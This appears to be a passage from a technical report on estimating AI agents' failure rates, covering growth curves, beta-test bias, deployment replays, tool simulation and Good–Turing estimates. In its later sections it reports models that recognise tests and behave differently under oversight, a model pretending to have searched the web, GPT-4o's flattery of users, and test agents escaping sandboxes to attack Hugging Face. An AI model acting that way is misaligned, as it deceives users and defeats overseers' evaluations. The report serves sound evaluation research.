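For example, suppose testers run 1,000 tasks on each of five versions of an agent and see 40, 25, 21, 19 and 18 failures. A curve with *k* = 40, β = 0.7 and *t* in thousands of tasks matches these closely. It predicts about 17 failures in the next 1,000 tasks, which would be run on a sixth version that doesn't exist yet.

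That forecast depends on the developers continuing to improve the agent as they have before. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* shows why this may not hold. A curve fitted to updates of the same base model may not apply to a newly trained one.

Cumulative totals can also hide a bad version. If the sixth version has 35 failures instead of 17, the cumulative rate rises only from 24.6 to 26.3 per 1,000 tasks, or 7%, although the new version fails almost twice as often as the fifth. Anyone using the new version needs that version's own failure rate, so the curve should supplement tests of that version, not replace them.

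### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Developers usually release a new version because they believe it is better. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao examined such replacements in a 2020 paper in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*. They found that the seemingly cautious method of starting from the old system's record and then adding the new system's test results can make the new system look too good, even if it is certain to be no worse than the old one.

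Suppose an assessor believes that the old system fails either once in 100 demands or once in 10,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. The developers then repair it. The repairs cut the failure rate to one in 1,000 if it was one in 100, and make no difference if it was one in 10,000. The new version passes 1,000 tests without a failure.

An assessor who keeps the old beliefs will reason that a bad system, which fails once in 100 demands, would almost certainly have failed in 1,000 tests. The assessor will therefore consider the bad case practically impossible and estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. But the repair made the bad system harder to detect. It now fails only once in 1,000 demands, so it has a 37% chance of passing all the tests. The correct probability that the assessor is dealing with this system is 29%, and the expected failure probability is 3.6 in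 10,000, more than three times the assessor's estimate.

There is a safer way to use a belief that the new version is better. Suppose the old record gives a 95% probability that the failure probability was below one in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The probability that both are true is at least 95% + 90% − 100%, or 85%, however the two beliefs are related.

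Without tests of the new version, this argument can never guarantee more than 90% confidence, however long the old system ran without failure. To reach 95%, the assessor needs either stronger grounds for believing that the new version is no worse or test results from the new version. Such grounds are hard to find for language models, because a new model can be better on average but worse on the tasks a particular customer uses most.

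### How long a version lasts

If evidence from earlier versions is of little use, testers have to collect new evidence while the current version is still in use. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, six weeks after GPT-5.4. By June, METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

Older models usually stay available for a while. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned to remove o3 from ChatGPT with 90 days' notice and GPT-4.5 with 30. Customers could use that time to test a replacement. The table shows how many failure-free tasks a day they would need to support a claim with 95% confidence.

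| Time available | Tasks a day to claim below 1 in 1,000 | Tasks a day to claim below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (notice for GPT-4.5) | 100 | 999 |
| 42 days (GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5) | 71 | 713 |
| 90 days (notice for o3) | 33 | 333 |

A large company could easily run 71 tasks a day, but somebody also has to check the results. At five minutes each, checking 2,995 tasks would take one reviewer 250 hours, or just over six weeks of full-time work, which is about when the next version would come out. Checking enough tasks for the stricter claim would take one reviewer more than a year.

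Several reviewers could finish sooner, and an automatic oracle could check the results in minutes, but the oracle's errors would then affect the estimate. A failure would also lengthen or restart the test. For an agent that fails on average once in 200 tasks, a failure-free run of 2,995 is practically impossible, so testers would do better to estimate its failure rate. Ten failures in 2,000 tasks would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24% to 0.92%.

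Providers see far more use of their models than any customer does. Goldman reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If each user sent only one message a week, OpenAI would receive 3,000 messages in about two seconds. But it wouldn't know which answers had failed, and the mix of requests would differ from most customers' own.

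## What field trials reveal about real use

A developer without a usage log can get one by letting people use the system before general release and recording what they ask it to do. Such a field trial is the most direct way to satisfy the Goel–Okumoto model's fifth assumption, that test inputs resemble those in real use. Software companies have long run these trials, which they call beta tests, but mostly to find faults. Even a trial with tens of thousands of users can fail to provide a usable operational profile.

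### What a trial has to provide

A trial gives a usable profile and a failure rate only if it meets four requirements:

- Its users and their environments are a fair sample of the eventual ones.
- The developer logs exposure, so that there is something to divide the failures by.
- An oracle finds the failures.
- The configuration stays fixed, or the log records every change.

Suppose a company gives its billing agent to 50 volunteers for a month, and they send it 2,000 tasks. If most of them are bookkeepers, the log will contain few vague requests like "can you sort out the Harris bill". If the company records complaints but not tasks, it can't tell whether twelve complaints mean a failure rate of 6% (out of 200 tasks) or 0.06% (out of 20,000). If nobody checks the invoices, the complaints will cover only the mistakes that volunteers notice. If the developers rewrite the agent's instructions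 every week, the month contains four trials of about 500 tasks each, and a week without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

The log also needs useful task categories. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend basing them on whatever predicts difficulty, such as task type, how hard the input is and whether the agent can find the evidence it needs. If the log records only each request's time and length, nobody can work these categories out later.

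### Who volunteers to test

Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues (2018) compared beta testers with standard users of software from ESET, a security software company that lets anyone download its beta versions. They believe their study, *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users*, was the first large public comparison of the two groups. After removing duplicates and ESET's own staff, they had records of 77,028 computers with the beta version and 499,142 with the standard one.

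The testers and standard users had very similar computers. About 35% of each group ran 32-bit systems, and only 52 of the standard users had a combination of processor speed, memory and Windows version that no tester had. However, the mix of countries was very different. The table shows the six countries that were among the 15 most common in both groups. The last column gives the weight each tester's result would need for the testers' mix of countries to match that of the standard users.

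| Country | Share of standard users | Share of beta testers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 16.2% | 3.0% | 5.4 |
| United States | 10.1% | 2.0% | 5.0 |
| India | 5.3% | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| Indonesia | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |
| Egypt | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Peru | 3.1% | 4.4% | 0.7 |

Mexico was the most common country among testers, with 7.4%, but was not in the standard users' top 15. If a fault affected 1% of installations in Iran and none elsewhere, it would appear on 0.03% of the testers' computers and 0.16% of the standard users'.

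Stavova and colleagues concluded that the testers represented the standard users reasonably well, since no large group of users was missing. That standard works well for finding faults, because a fault can appear if some testers have the computer or language settings that trigger it. Estimating the failure rate also requires the groups to be in the right proportions, or at least in known proportions, so that the results can be reweighted.

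The study has little data on how people used the program after installing it. One of the few actions it recorded was opening the screen for changing the installation folder, which 2.6% of testers and 1.1% of standard users did. The testers' profile therefore overstated standard users' use of that screen by a factor of more than two.

Mozilla's *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010) reports a survey of people testing its Firefox browser, with over 30,000 replies from about 7% of beta users. Of those who replied, 96% were male, over 75% were under 35, and 71% rated themselves technically advanced. Mozilla called the sample "far from representative" of Firefox users in general. It published no matching survey of ordinary users, so how much the two groups differed is unknown, and the 7% who replied may not have been typical testers either.

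Volunteers can still be typical of users overall on the measure being studied. Fewer than 3% of the pre-release users whom Mozilla asked to share performance data agreed. But nearly every copy of Firefox already reported its start-up time, so Mozilla could compare the volunteers with users overall. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) found no significant difference. The volunteers' start-up times were about 2% shorter on average, with a margin of error from roughly 10% shorter to 6% longer.

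This shows only that the volunteers' start-up times were typical; their crash rates may not have been. The method is more useful than the result, because a developer that records even one relevant measurement for all users can check whether its volunteers are typical in that respect.

Another check is to release a feature to a random group while letting other users opt in. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young, Ngatia and Dillon (2026) use both kinds of data from a large technology company and report that analysts can feasibly recover the feature's true effect from the users who opted in. Estimating a failure rate for rare demands that volunteers seldom make would be harder than estimating a feature's effect.

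### Counting crashes before and after release

Even with millions of users, a company can get contradictory answers about whether its test version is more reliable than its released one. Mozilla had two dashboards for Firefox crashes. One divided the crash reports Mozilla received by the number of copies in use each day, and it showed the beta version crashing less than the released one. The other divided automatically recorded crashes by hours of use, and it showed the beta crashing more.

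According to an engineer's reply in Mozilla's *Investigate why Beta's crash rates are better than Release*, the beta version's crash rate looked better partly because users of the released version were more likely to send in crash reports. If both versions crash four times a day for every 100 copies in use, but users report three of the four crashes in the released version and only two in the beta, the beta's reported crash rate is a third lower. Mozilla's engineers also suggested that people might leave the released version open for longer, which would lower its crash rate per hour but not per copy.

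The crash rate in the first days after a release is also misleading. *Better or worse* (2017), a post about Firefox's crash data, explains that the browser installs updates when it restarts, so people whose browsers crash often tend to get the new version first. They have also used it for only a short time, so their crashes are divided by few hours of use.

For example, suppose 10% of users have ten crashes per 1,000 hours and everyone else has one. The average is 1.9. If the crash-prone users make up 40% of those who update on the first day, the new version starts with a rate of 4.6, which then falls to 1.9 as other people update. Nobody has fixed anything, but a growth model fitted to those weeks would show the drop of almost 60% as reliability growth.

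### The Windows update that deleted files

In October 2018, Microsoft released an update to Windows 10 that deleted some users' files, and stopped the release after two days. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that a fix for an earlier problem caused the fault. Windows lets users move folders such as Documents to another drive. After the previous update, some users who had done this complained about an empty duplicate of the old folder, so Microsoft added code to remove it. Together with another change, the new code deleted the old folder even when it still had files in it.

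According to Fortune (2018), testers had already reported the data loss through the Feedback Hub, the app that members of Microsoft's test program use, but nobody flagged it because it seemed to affect only a few people. PCWorld also wrote that Microsoft had apparently overlooked earlier reports.

Microsoft said that 0.01% of installations had led to reports of lost files. A trial needs about 30,000 installations to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure that rare. If 100,000 testers had installed the update, about ten would have reported lost files, and their reports would have been easy to miss among thousands of others. The real rate may have been higher, because some people may not have noticed or reported the loss. The rate might also have differed among ordinary users, since only people who manually checked for updates had received this one.

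This trial had enough testers to find the failure, but Microsoft mostly judged reports by how many there were. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its average severity. Suppose one installation in 100 causes a crash that wastes a minute of the user's time, and one in 10,000 destroys files that take 100 hours to replace. The average loss per installation is 0.01 minutes from crashes and 0.6 minutes from destroyed files, so the risk from destroyed files is 60 times as high, although they produce 1% as many reports.

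Microsoft then added a field to the Feedback Hub where testers could say how severe a problem was. It gave the repaired version to its testers first. CRN's *Microsoft Resumes Windows 10 October 2018 Rollout* reports that the company resumed the general release after finding no further evidence of data loss among these testers or on the millions of devices that already had the update.

### When users like the failure

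OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model too flattering, but it passed an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and that its other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no evaluation of flattery in its release process, and it launched the update despite their doubts.

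The users in this trial were real, and a version under an A/B test normally stays fixed, so the test probably met two of the four requirements. The weak point was the oracle, because users may enjoy flattery even though it is a failure. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. An A/B test that measured what users liked could therefore hardly have detected the problem.

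Suppose the old version fails in 4% of conversations and users give half of those failures a thumbs-down, so the thumbs-down rate is 2%. The new version has half as many ordinary failures, but it also flatters users harmfully in another 4% of conversations, and none of those users complain. It fails in 6% of conversations, but its thumbs-down rate is only 1%. A trial that compared thumbs-down rates would therefore favor the worse version, and adding more users would make the estimated rates more precise without correcting the error.

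In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short trial would miss a failure that takes weeks of conversation to do harm. OpenAI promised to let more users test models before release, but that would help only if somebody also judged the answers by a different standard.

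Zhao suggests letting a language model label every result while experts check a sample. The sample shows how often the model is wrong, and the assessor can correct for it. If the judge catches a share *s* of the real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good results, and the true failure rate is *P*, the share it flags in total is

$$q = sP + f(1-P), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

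If the judge catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 2% of good results and flags 4% of all results, the true failure rate is 2.6%. If it wrongly flags 3% of good results instead, the true rate is 1.3%. The assessor therefore needs to know *f*, the share of good results wrongly flagged, precisely. Experts would have to check about 3,000 good results to estimate it to within half a percentage point.

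The correction works only for failures the experts recognize. Zhao points out that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they all share. OpenAI's expert testers came close to identifying the problem with GPT-4o, but they lacked a definition of the failure.

### Replaying real conversations

A company with a released product can test its next model on requests from real users before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

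Williams and colleagues picked user messages at random and deleted everything that came after them in each conversation. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged whether the reply contained any of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast for the new model. After release, they applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

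Analyzing a usage log is operational testing in nearly its original sense, because the inputs arrive with the frequencies of real use. With 1.3 million conversations and *s* = 2, Tunctürk and colleagues' method for usage logs gives each type of request an interval less than two millionths wide. The main uncertainty is about who is missing from the log. Williams and colleagues left out users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats, employees, business accounts, the programming agent Codex, customers who reach the model through their own software, and any conversation with an attached file. A company building a billing agent would belong to one of these groups.

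Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the actual rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that they were usually within a factor of two to five. When the rate of some misbehavior rose by at least half or fell by at least a third, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For disallowed content alone, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, which is further evidence that hard cases are a poor guide to rates.

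Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates before looking at the results. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, because many rates hardly changed. Among the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecast was closer than that assumption for eight.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and there were 35.2, or 21 times as many. To find the cause, they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users later had with GPT-5.4 itself. This splits the error into two factors:

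$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}} = \frac{\text{rate on old conversations}}{\text{rate on new conversations}}\times\frac{\text{rate on new conversations}}{\text{actual rate}}$$

The first factor measures the change in what users ask. The second measures the difference between the test setup and the real service, since the model and the conversations are the same in both. The two can cancel out, so a forecast can be accurate by luck. For GPT-5.4, the second factor caused most of the large errors. If the test setup had matched the real service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

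Replaying conversations therefore comes closer to meeting the four requirements than the other trials do. It counts the exposure, draws the requests from real use and keeps the new model fixed, but it relies on a model as the oracle and can't fully reproduce the service. It also covers only the kinds of misbehavior on the list. A wrong answer to a billing question doesn't count if it breaks no rule, so these rates are not estimates of how often ChatGPT fails its users.

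### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 could recognize one. They gave another copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it thought it was being tested or was considering how its work would be checked.

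| Sign of awareness | Conventional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy identifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |
| The model says it may be in an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–27% | 0.018% |

The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

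Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases but never when it is thinking about oversight. In a test where it thinks about oversight 76% of the time, the measured rate would be 0.24%, a quarter of the rate in real use. For replayed conversations, all three signs of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use, so this kind of error should be very small.

These results resolve much of the objection for ordinary chat. They are weaker evidence about a model that hides its suspicions, because two of the three measures rely on what the model writes in its reasoning. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models may reason less openly. The method also reduces the problem only if the replayed conversation looks real, and with agents, every file and tool has to look real as well.

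### Harder tasks for better agents

A profile from a trial describes how people use the system at that time, and the system's quality affects what they ask of it. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and 10% of its tasks are hard. Its overall failure rate is 3.8%. A new version fails half as often on both kinds of task, so users trust it with more hard tasks, which rise to 40% of the total. The overall failure rate is now 4.6%, even though the agent has improved.

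Reweighting the results to the old mix of tasks gives 1.9%, the right figure for judging whether the developers improved the agent, but customers will experience 4.6%. Nobody could have calculated the 4.6% from a trial of the old version, because it depends on tasks that users weren't yet sending.

Judging by the factor of 2.5, changes in use between versions of the GPT-5 models caused fairly small errors. Williams and colleagues caution that this may not hold when a model gains new abilities, and they note that world events, new tools and seasonal habits can also change use. The median variation in rates of misbehavior while a single model was in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions, not from changes in use.

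Forecasts were less accurate when they relied on an outdated profile. WildChat is a much older public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when researchers offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three GPT-5 models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more only 64% of the time.

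An error of a factor of 2.44 is tolerable for a rough ranking of risks, especially since outsiders can't get OpenAI's own logs. An estimate that imprecise would be a poor basis for judging the billing service in Zhao's example, whose limit for serious failures was 2.5%. If the estimate were 1.8%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.4%.

Zhao recommends giving each profile a date, a list of gaps in its coverage and a list of changes that would require a new profile. A profile should be judged by whether it helps predict failures in the next period of use. Between full assessments, a developer can check a small sample of tasks to see whether the mix has changed. Rare but important tasks need to be collected separately, because a small sample may miss them.

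### Agents that change their surroundings

When a new chat model answers differently from its predecessor, the rest of the old conversation becomes unusable, but everything before that answer is still valid. An agent also makes lasting changes outside the conversation. If a billing agent merges two customer records on Monday, every task on Tuesday starts from the altered database. The demands in the log therefore depend partly on the agent that produced it, and a new agent would have created different ones.

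Most developers can't test an unreleased agent on live systems, because it might cause the harm they are trying to predict, but they can simulate its tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a bank, does this for its customer-service agents. Tools that only look something up may stay live, while tools that change something return made-up responses in the right format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the method has caught failed tool calls and a misconfigured server.

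Nubank could run 3,000 conversations in five hours. If none failed, that would be enough to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, but only for simulated customers and tools. According to *Screen Before You Serve*, the simulation does not test slow responses, lasting changes to data or side effects. Nubank uses it to reject bad versions and relies on live evaluation to decide what to deploy.

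OpenAI has tried a more detailed simulation. Williams and colleagues randomly selected about 120,000 records of employees working with Codex from those for which they had the complete code. A language model simulated the tools. It could see what the tools had returned in the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search earlier tool responses, and use read-only access to network services.

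To measure how realistic this was, they gave GPT-5.4 pairs of endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When they simulated GPT-5.4 itself, its rates of misbehavior were similar to those in the real sessions.

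This is the best evidence so far that a developer can estimate an agent's failure rate in a realistic environment before release. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge of realism, so it may have missed flaws in its own simulations. The records of the original session are also less useful when the new agent takes a very different route. The users were OpenAI's own employees, who probably differ from its customers at least as much as beta testers do.

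Simulations also don't always keep agents away from real systems. Pan and colleagues cite several 2026 security tests in which agents got out of their test environments and affected outside systems. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so their decisions weren't independent and 58% isn't a valid failure rate. The incident counts as one failure in one trial, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the probability of failure. The agents also had a security task that ordinary users would rarely set, and developers usually reduce the safeguards for such tests. The incident shows what can happen, but we can't use it to estimate a failure rate for normal use.

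### What a field log should record

Pan and colleagues think the main obstacle to measuring agents' reliability is a lack of suitable records. They know of no public collection that tracks both agents' failures and how much people use them in the field over time. Their driverless car example works because California requires companies to report miles driven as well as disengagements.

For agents, they would define the failure before collecting any data. It might be an unsafe tool call, the use of outdated memory or a departure from the permitted environment. Each record should then include:

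- the exposure, in hours of work or tool calls
- the version of the model and other software, the documents it could search, its memory and the rules limiting its actions
- what the agent looked up, which tools it used and what it changed, including its own memory
- which permissions the system checked, when people intervened and when one agent handed work to another
- how severe the failure was, whether the system recovered and what the developers did about it.

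Suppose a company logs 12 unsafe tool calls in 600,000, or two per 100,000. If the log also shows that the developers tightened the agent's permissions halfway through those calls, and that ten of the unsafe calls came before the change, the rate fell from 3.3 to 0.7 per 100,000. If the log didn't record the agent's version and permissions, the company would have only the average rate across two different systems.

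A log this detailed will contain customers' names, prices and private messages. Pan and colleagues would let companies protect that content if they keep enough to reconstruct what happened. They also note that companies often treat field data as their own property, and call on them to share more of it with researchers.

Public lists of incidents can't fill the gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, published between 2022 and 2026. A second reviewer checked every record. In 336 of them, a generative AI agent had acted, and 81 of those cases (24%) caused actual harm.

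That 24% is the share of published incidents that caused harm. It doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in use, because the list doesn't include the number of tasks they completed. The 81 harmful cases would be about eight per million if agents had completed ten million tasks in that period, and about eight per billion if they had completed ten billion. Harmful incidents are also more likely to be published than harmless ones.

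Trends in such a list are just as hard to interpret. If incidents rose from 50 to 150 in a year while use grew tenfold, the number of incidents per task would have fallen by 70%. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify the causes of failures but don't calculate rates from them.

The registry is more useful for showing what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Those cases cover only three of the registry's twelve categories of "surface", the part of a system where the problem arises. Every case involves an attacker, but the registry contains 92 safety failures in which nobody was attacking the agent.

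## Estimating failure modes that have not yet appeared

If an agent's failures are scattered at random across every task, there is no true number of residual faults. Testers can still estimate how likely the agent is to fail in a way nobody has seen before, which matters because developers usually write checks only for failures they know about.

### Sorting failures into kinds

A failure mode is a set of failures that testers treat as the same kind, such as billing the wrong customer. In a conventional program, testers can group failures by the fix that stops them. An agent's failures may have no such fix, so testers have to group them by what went wrong, and different testers will group them differently.

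Suppose testers run 1,000 sessions of a billing agent with a fixed configuration, and 45 sessions fail. They sort the failures into 12 kinds, seven of which occur 14, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2 times, while the other five occur once each. Three of those five are an invoice sent to an old address, one sent to the wrong branch and one sent to a former employee. Another tester might group all three as "sent to the wrong place", which would leave ten kinds, only two of them seen once.

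*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* describes a 2025 procedure for building such categories. People read a small sample of failures and draw up a first list of categories. A language model then assigns each remaining failure to a category on the list or to "other", and new patterns are added to the list until no more turn up. The final list covers the failures already collected, but the procedure doesn't estimate how many future failures will fit it.

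### The Good–Turing estimate

The chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. The billing agent had 5 such kinds in 1,000 sessions, so its chance is about 0.5%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces this estimate to the work of Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

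This is because only the five sessions with one-off failures had a kind of failure that appears in none of the other 999. If the 1,000 sessions happened in a random order, each was equally likely to be last, so the last one had a 5 in 1,000 chance of showing a new kind of failure.

The same result follows from the probabilities. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a session shows failure kind *i*. A kind is still unseen after *n* sessions with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance that the next session shows an unseen kind is, on average,

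$$U_n = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

For a kind to appear exactly once in *n* + 1 sessions, it has to occur in one of them and be absent from the other *n*. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once, its expected value after *n* + 1 sessions is

$$E[f_1] = \sum_i (n+1)\,p_i(1-p_i)^n = (n+1)\,U_n$$

Dividing by *n* + 1 gives *U*ₙ exactly. Testers who have run only *n* sessions divide by *n* instead, which makes the estimate very slightly too high on average.

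The agent's 4.5% failure rate includes the 0.5%, so about one failure in nine should be of a kind the developers haven't seen.

The estimate is imprecise because so few kinds of failure appeared only once. If *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, a common approximation to the estimate's standard error is √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*. Here that is 0.3 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a much looser guarantee that holds whatever the probabilities are. With 1,000 sessions, it places the estimate within 16 percentage points of the true chance 95% of the time.

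The choice of categories can matter more than chance. The table below applies the estimate to the same 45 failures, sorted in four ways.

| How testers sort the failures | Kinds | Seen once | Chance that the next session shows a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category for all failures | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Three delivery errors merged | 10 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Original categories | 12 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Every failure in its own category | 45 | 45 | 4.5% |

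Testers therefore need to write down their rules for sorting failures before they use the estimate, and the categories should match the decisions that depend on them. If one address check would stop all three delivery errors, merging them into one category makes sense.

### Comparison with the Goel–Okumoto residual

Testers could also fit the Goel–Okumoto model to the times when each kind of failure first appeared. Given the counts above, the average first appearance should come about a third of the way through the test. In that case, the model estimates 13.6 kinds in total, of which 1.6 have not yet appeared, and a 0.34% chance that the next session shows a new one.

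That chance is fairly close to the Good–Turing estimate, but the Goel–Okumoto model also implies that the list of failure kinds is nearly complete, because it assumes that every kind is equally likely to appear. The agent's most common kind appeared 14 times as often as its rarest observed ones, so the unseen kinds are probably rarer still, and there may be many of them. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require equal rates or a finite number of kinds, but it doesn't estimate how many kinds remain unseen.

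### Species in software testing

Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest also want to know which species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their statistics to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. It counted the different paths that inputs took through the program, as ecologists count species.

In one example, a fuzzer called AFL ran on an image library for 12 hours and tried 63.6 million inputs. By then, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. AFL showed only the time since the last new path, which could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

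The program never crashed. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, Böhme treats the chance of a new species as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. If the inputs are independent, however, the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests gives a limit of 0.05 in a million after 12 hours, about 150 times lower. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for showing how much of the program's behavior is still untested.

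Ecologists also estimate the total number of species. Böhme used a formula called Chao1, which adds to the number already seen

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

For the billing agent, Chao1 gives about six unseen kinds of failure, compared with 1.6 from the Goel–Okumoto model. A related formula predicts 3.4 new kinds in the next 1,000 sessions, compared with 1.4 from Goel–Okumoto. Chao1 is meant as a lower limit, but it is sensitive to small counts. It would have given 12 unseen kinds if only one kind, rather than two, had appeared exactly twice.

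Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours each. The estimated total was within 10% of its final value after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. The final value was also an estimate, so the test measured whether the estimates stabilized, not whether they were accurate. The estimate for the encryption library OpenSSL had not stabilized. It rose from about 1,450 paths after 48 hours to about 1,630 after 100 hours, by which time the fuzzer had already found 1,444.

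Part of the problem is that AFL keeps inputs that reach new paths and makes further inputs from them, so the probability of reaching each path changes during the test. The number of paths can level off for hours and then jump. A tester who changes the tasks to follow up on an agent's interesting failures would cause the same error.

Another error arises when one input belongs to several species. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the 100th input reaches a new part of a program and the number of code sections seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one section seen once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

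On eight programs, this method's median error was about a fifth of the Good–Turing error. Both methods greatly overestimated the chance of finding a bug, because most new code contains none. Treating failures themselves as the species removes that source of error, but an agent can still fail in several new ways in one session. If the billing agent's five one-off failures had all occurred in two sessions, the estimated chance that the next session shows something new would be 0.2% instead of 0.5%.

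### Uses with language models

Researchers have applied the Good–Turing estimate to language models' training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* use it to study false statements. They use the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate the chance that a new fact wasn't in the data. *Forking* (2026) uses the same method to estimate how often a familiar passage will continue in a way that the training text didn't contain.

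*Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) comes closest to sorting failures, since it classifies the causes of past security faults. It accepts a list of categories as complete only if the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new category is below 5% and Chao1 estimates fewer than one missing category. The billing agent's list would fail both tests, because 5 of its 45 failures (11%) are the only ones of their kind and Chao1 estimates about six missing kinds. Language models applied the finished categories consistently in repeated sessions, but this doesn't show that several people would sort the cases the same way.

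### Forecasting one behavior at a larger scale

The Good–Turing estimate covers the next session, and ecologists usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the size of their sample. A service with millions of users needs a much longer forecast. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of showing it, but a million requests should produce about ten cases.

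*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, introduced a way to make such forecasts for a behavior chosen in advance. The method uses a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behavior when given that exact query. If the model refuses a query 9,999 times out of 10,000 and shows the behavior once, the elicitation probability is 0.01%, and a single reply would almost certainly be a refusal.

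The method has five steps:

1. Draw a test set, such as 1,000 queries, from the distribution expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability that the model writes one specific text.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least ψ.
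5. Extend the line to the share that matches the larger scale, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches, the line is equivalent to

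$$-\ln Q(n) = k\,n^{-c}$$

where *k* and *c* are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln *Q* by the same fraction.

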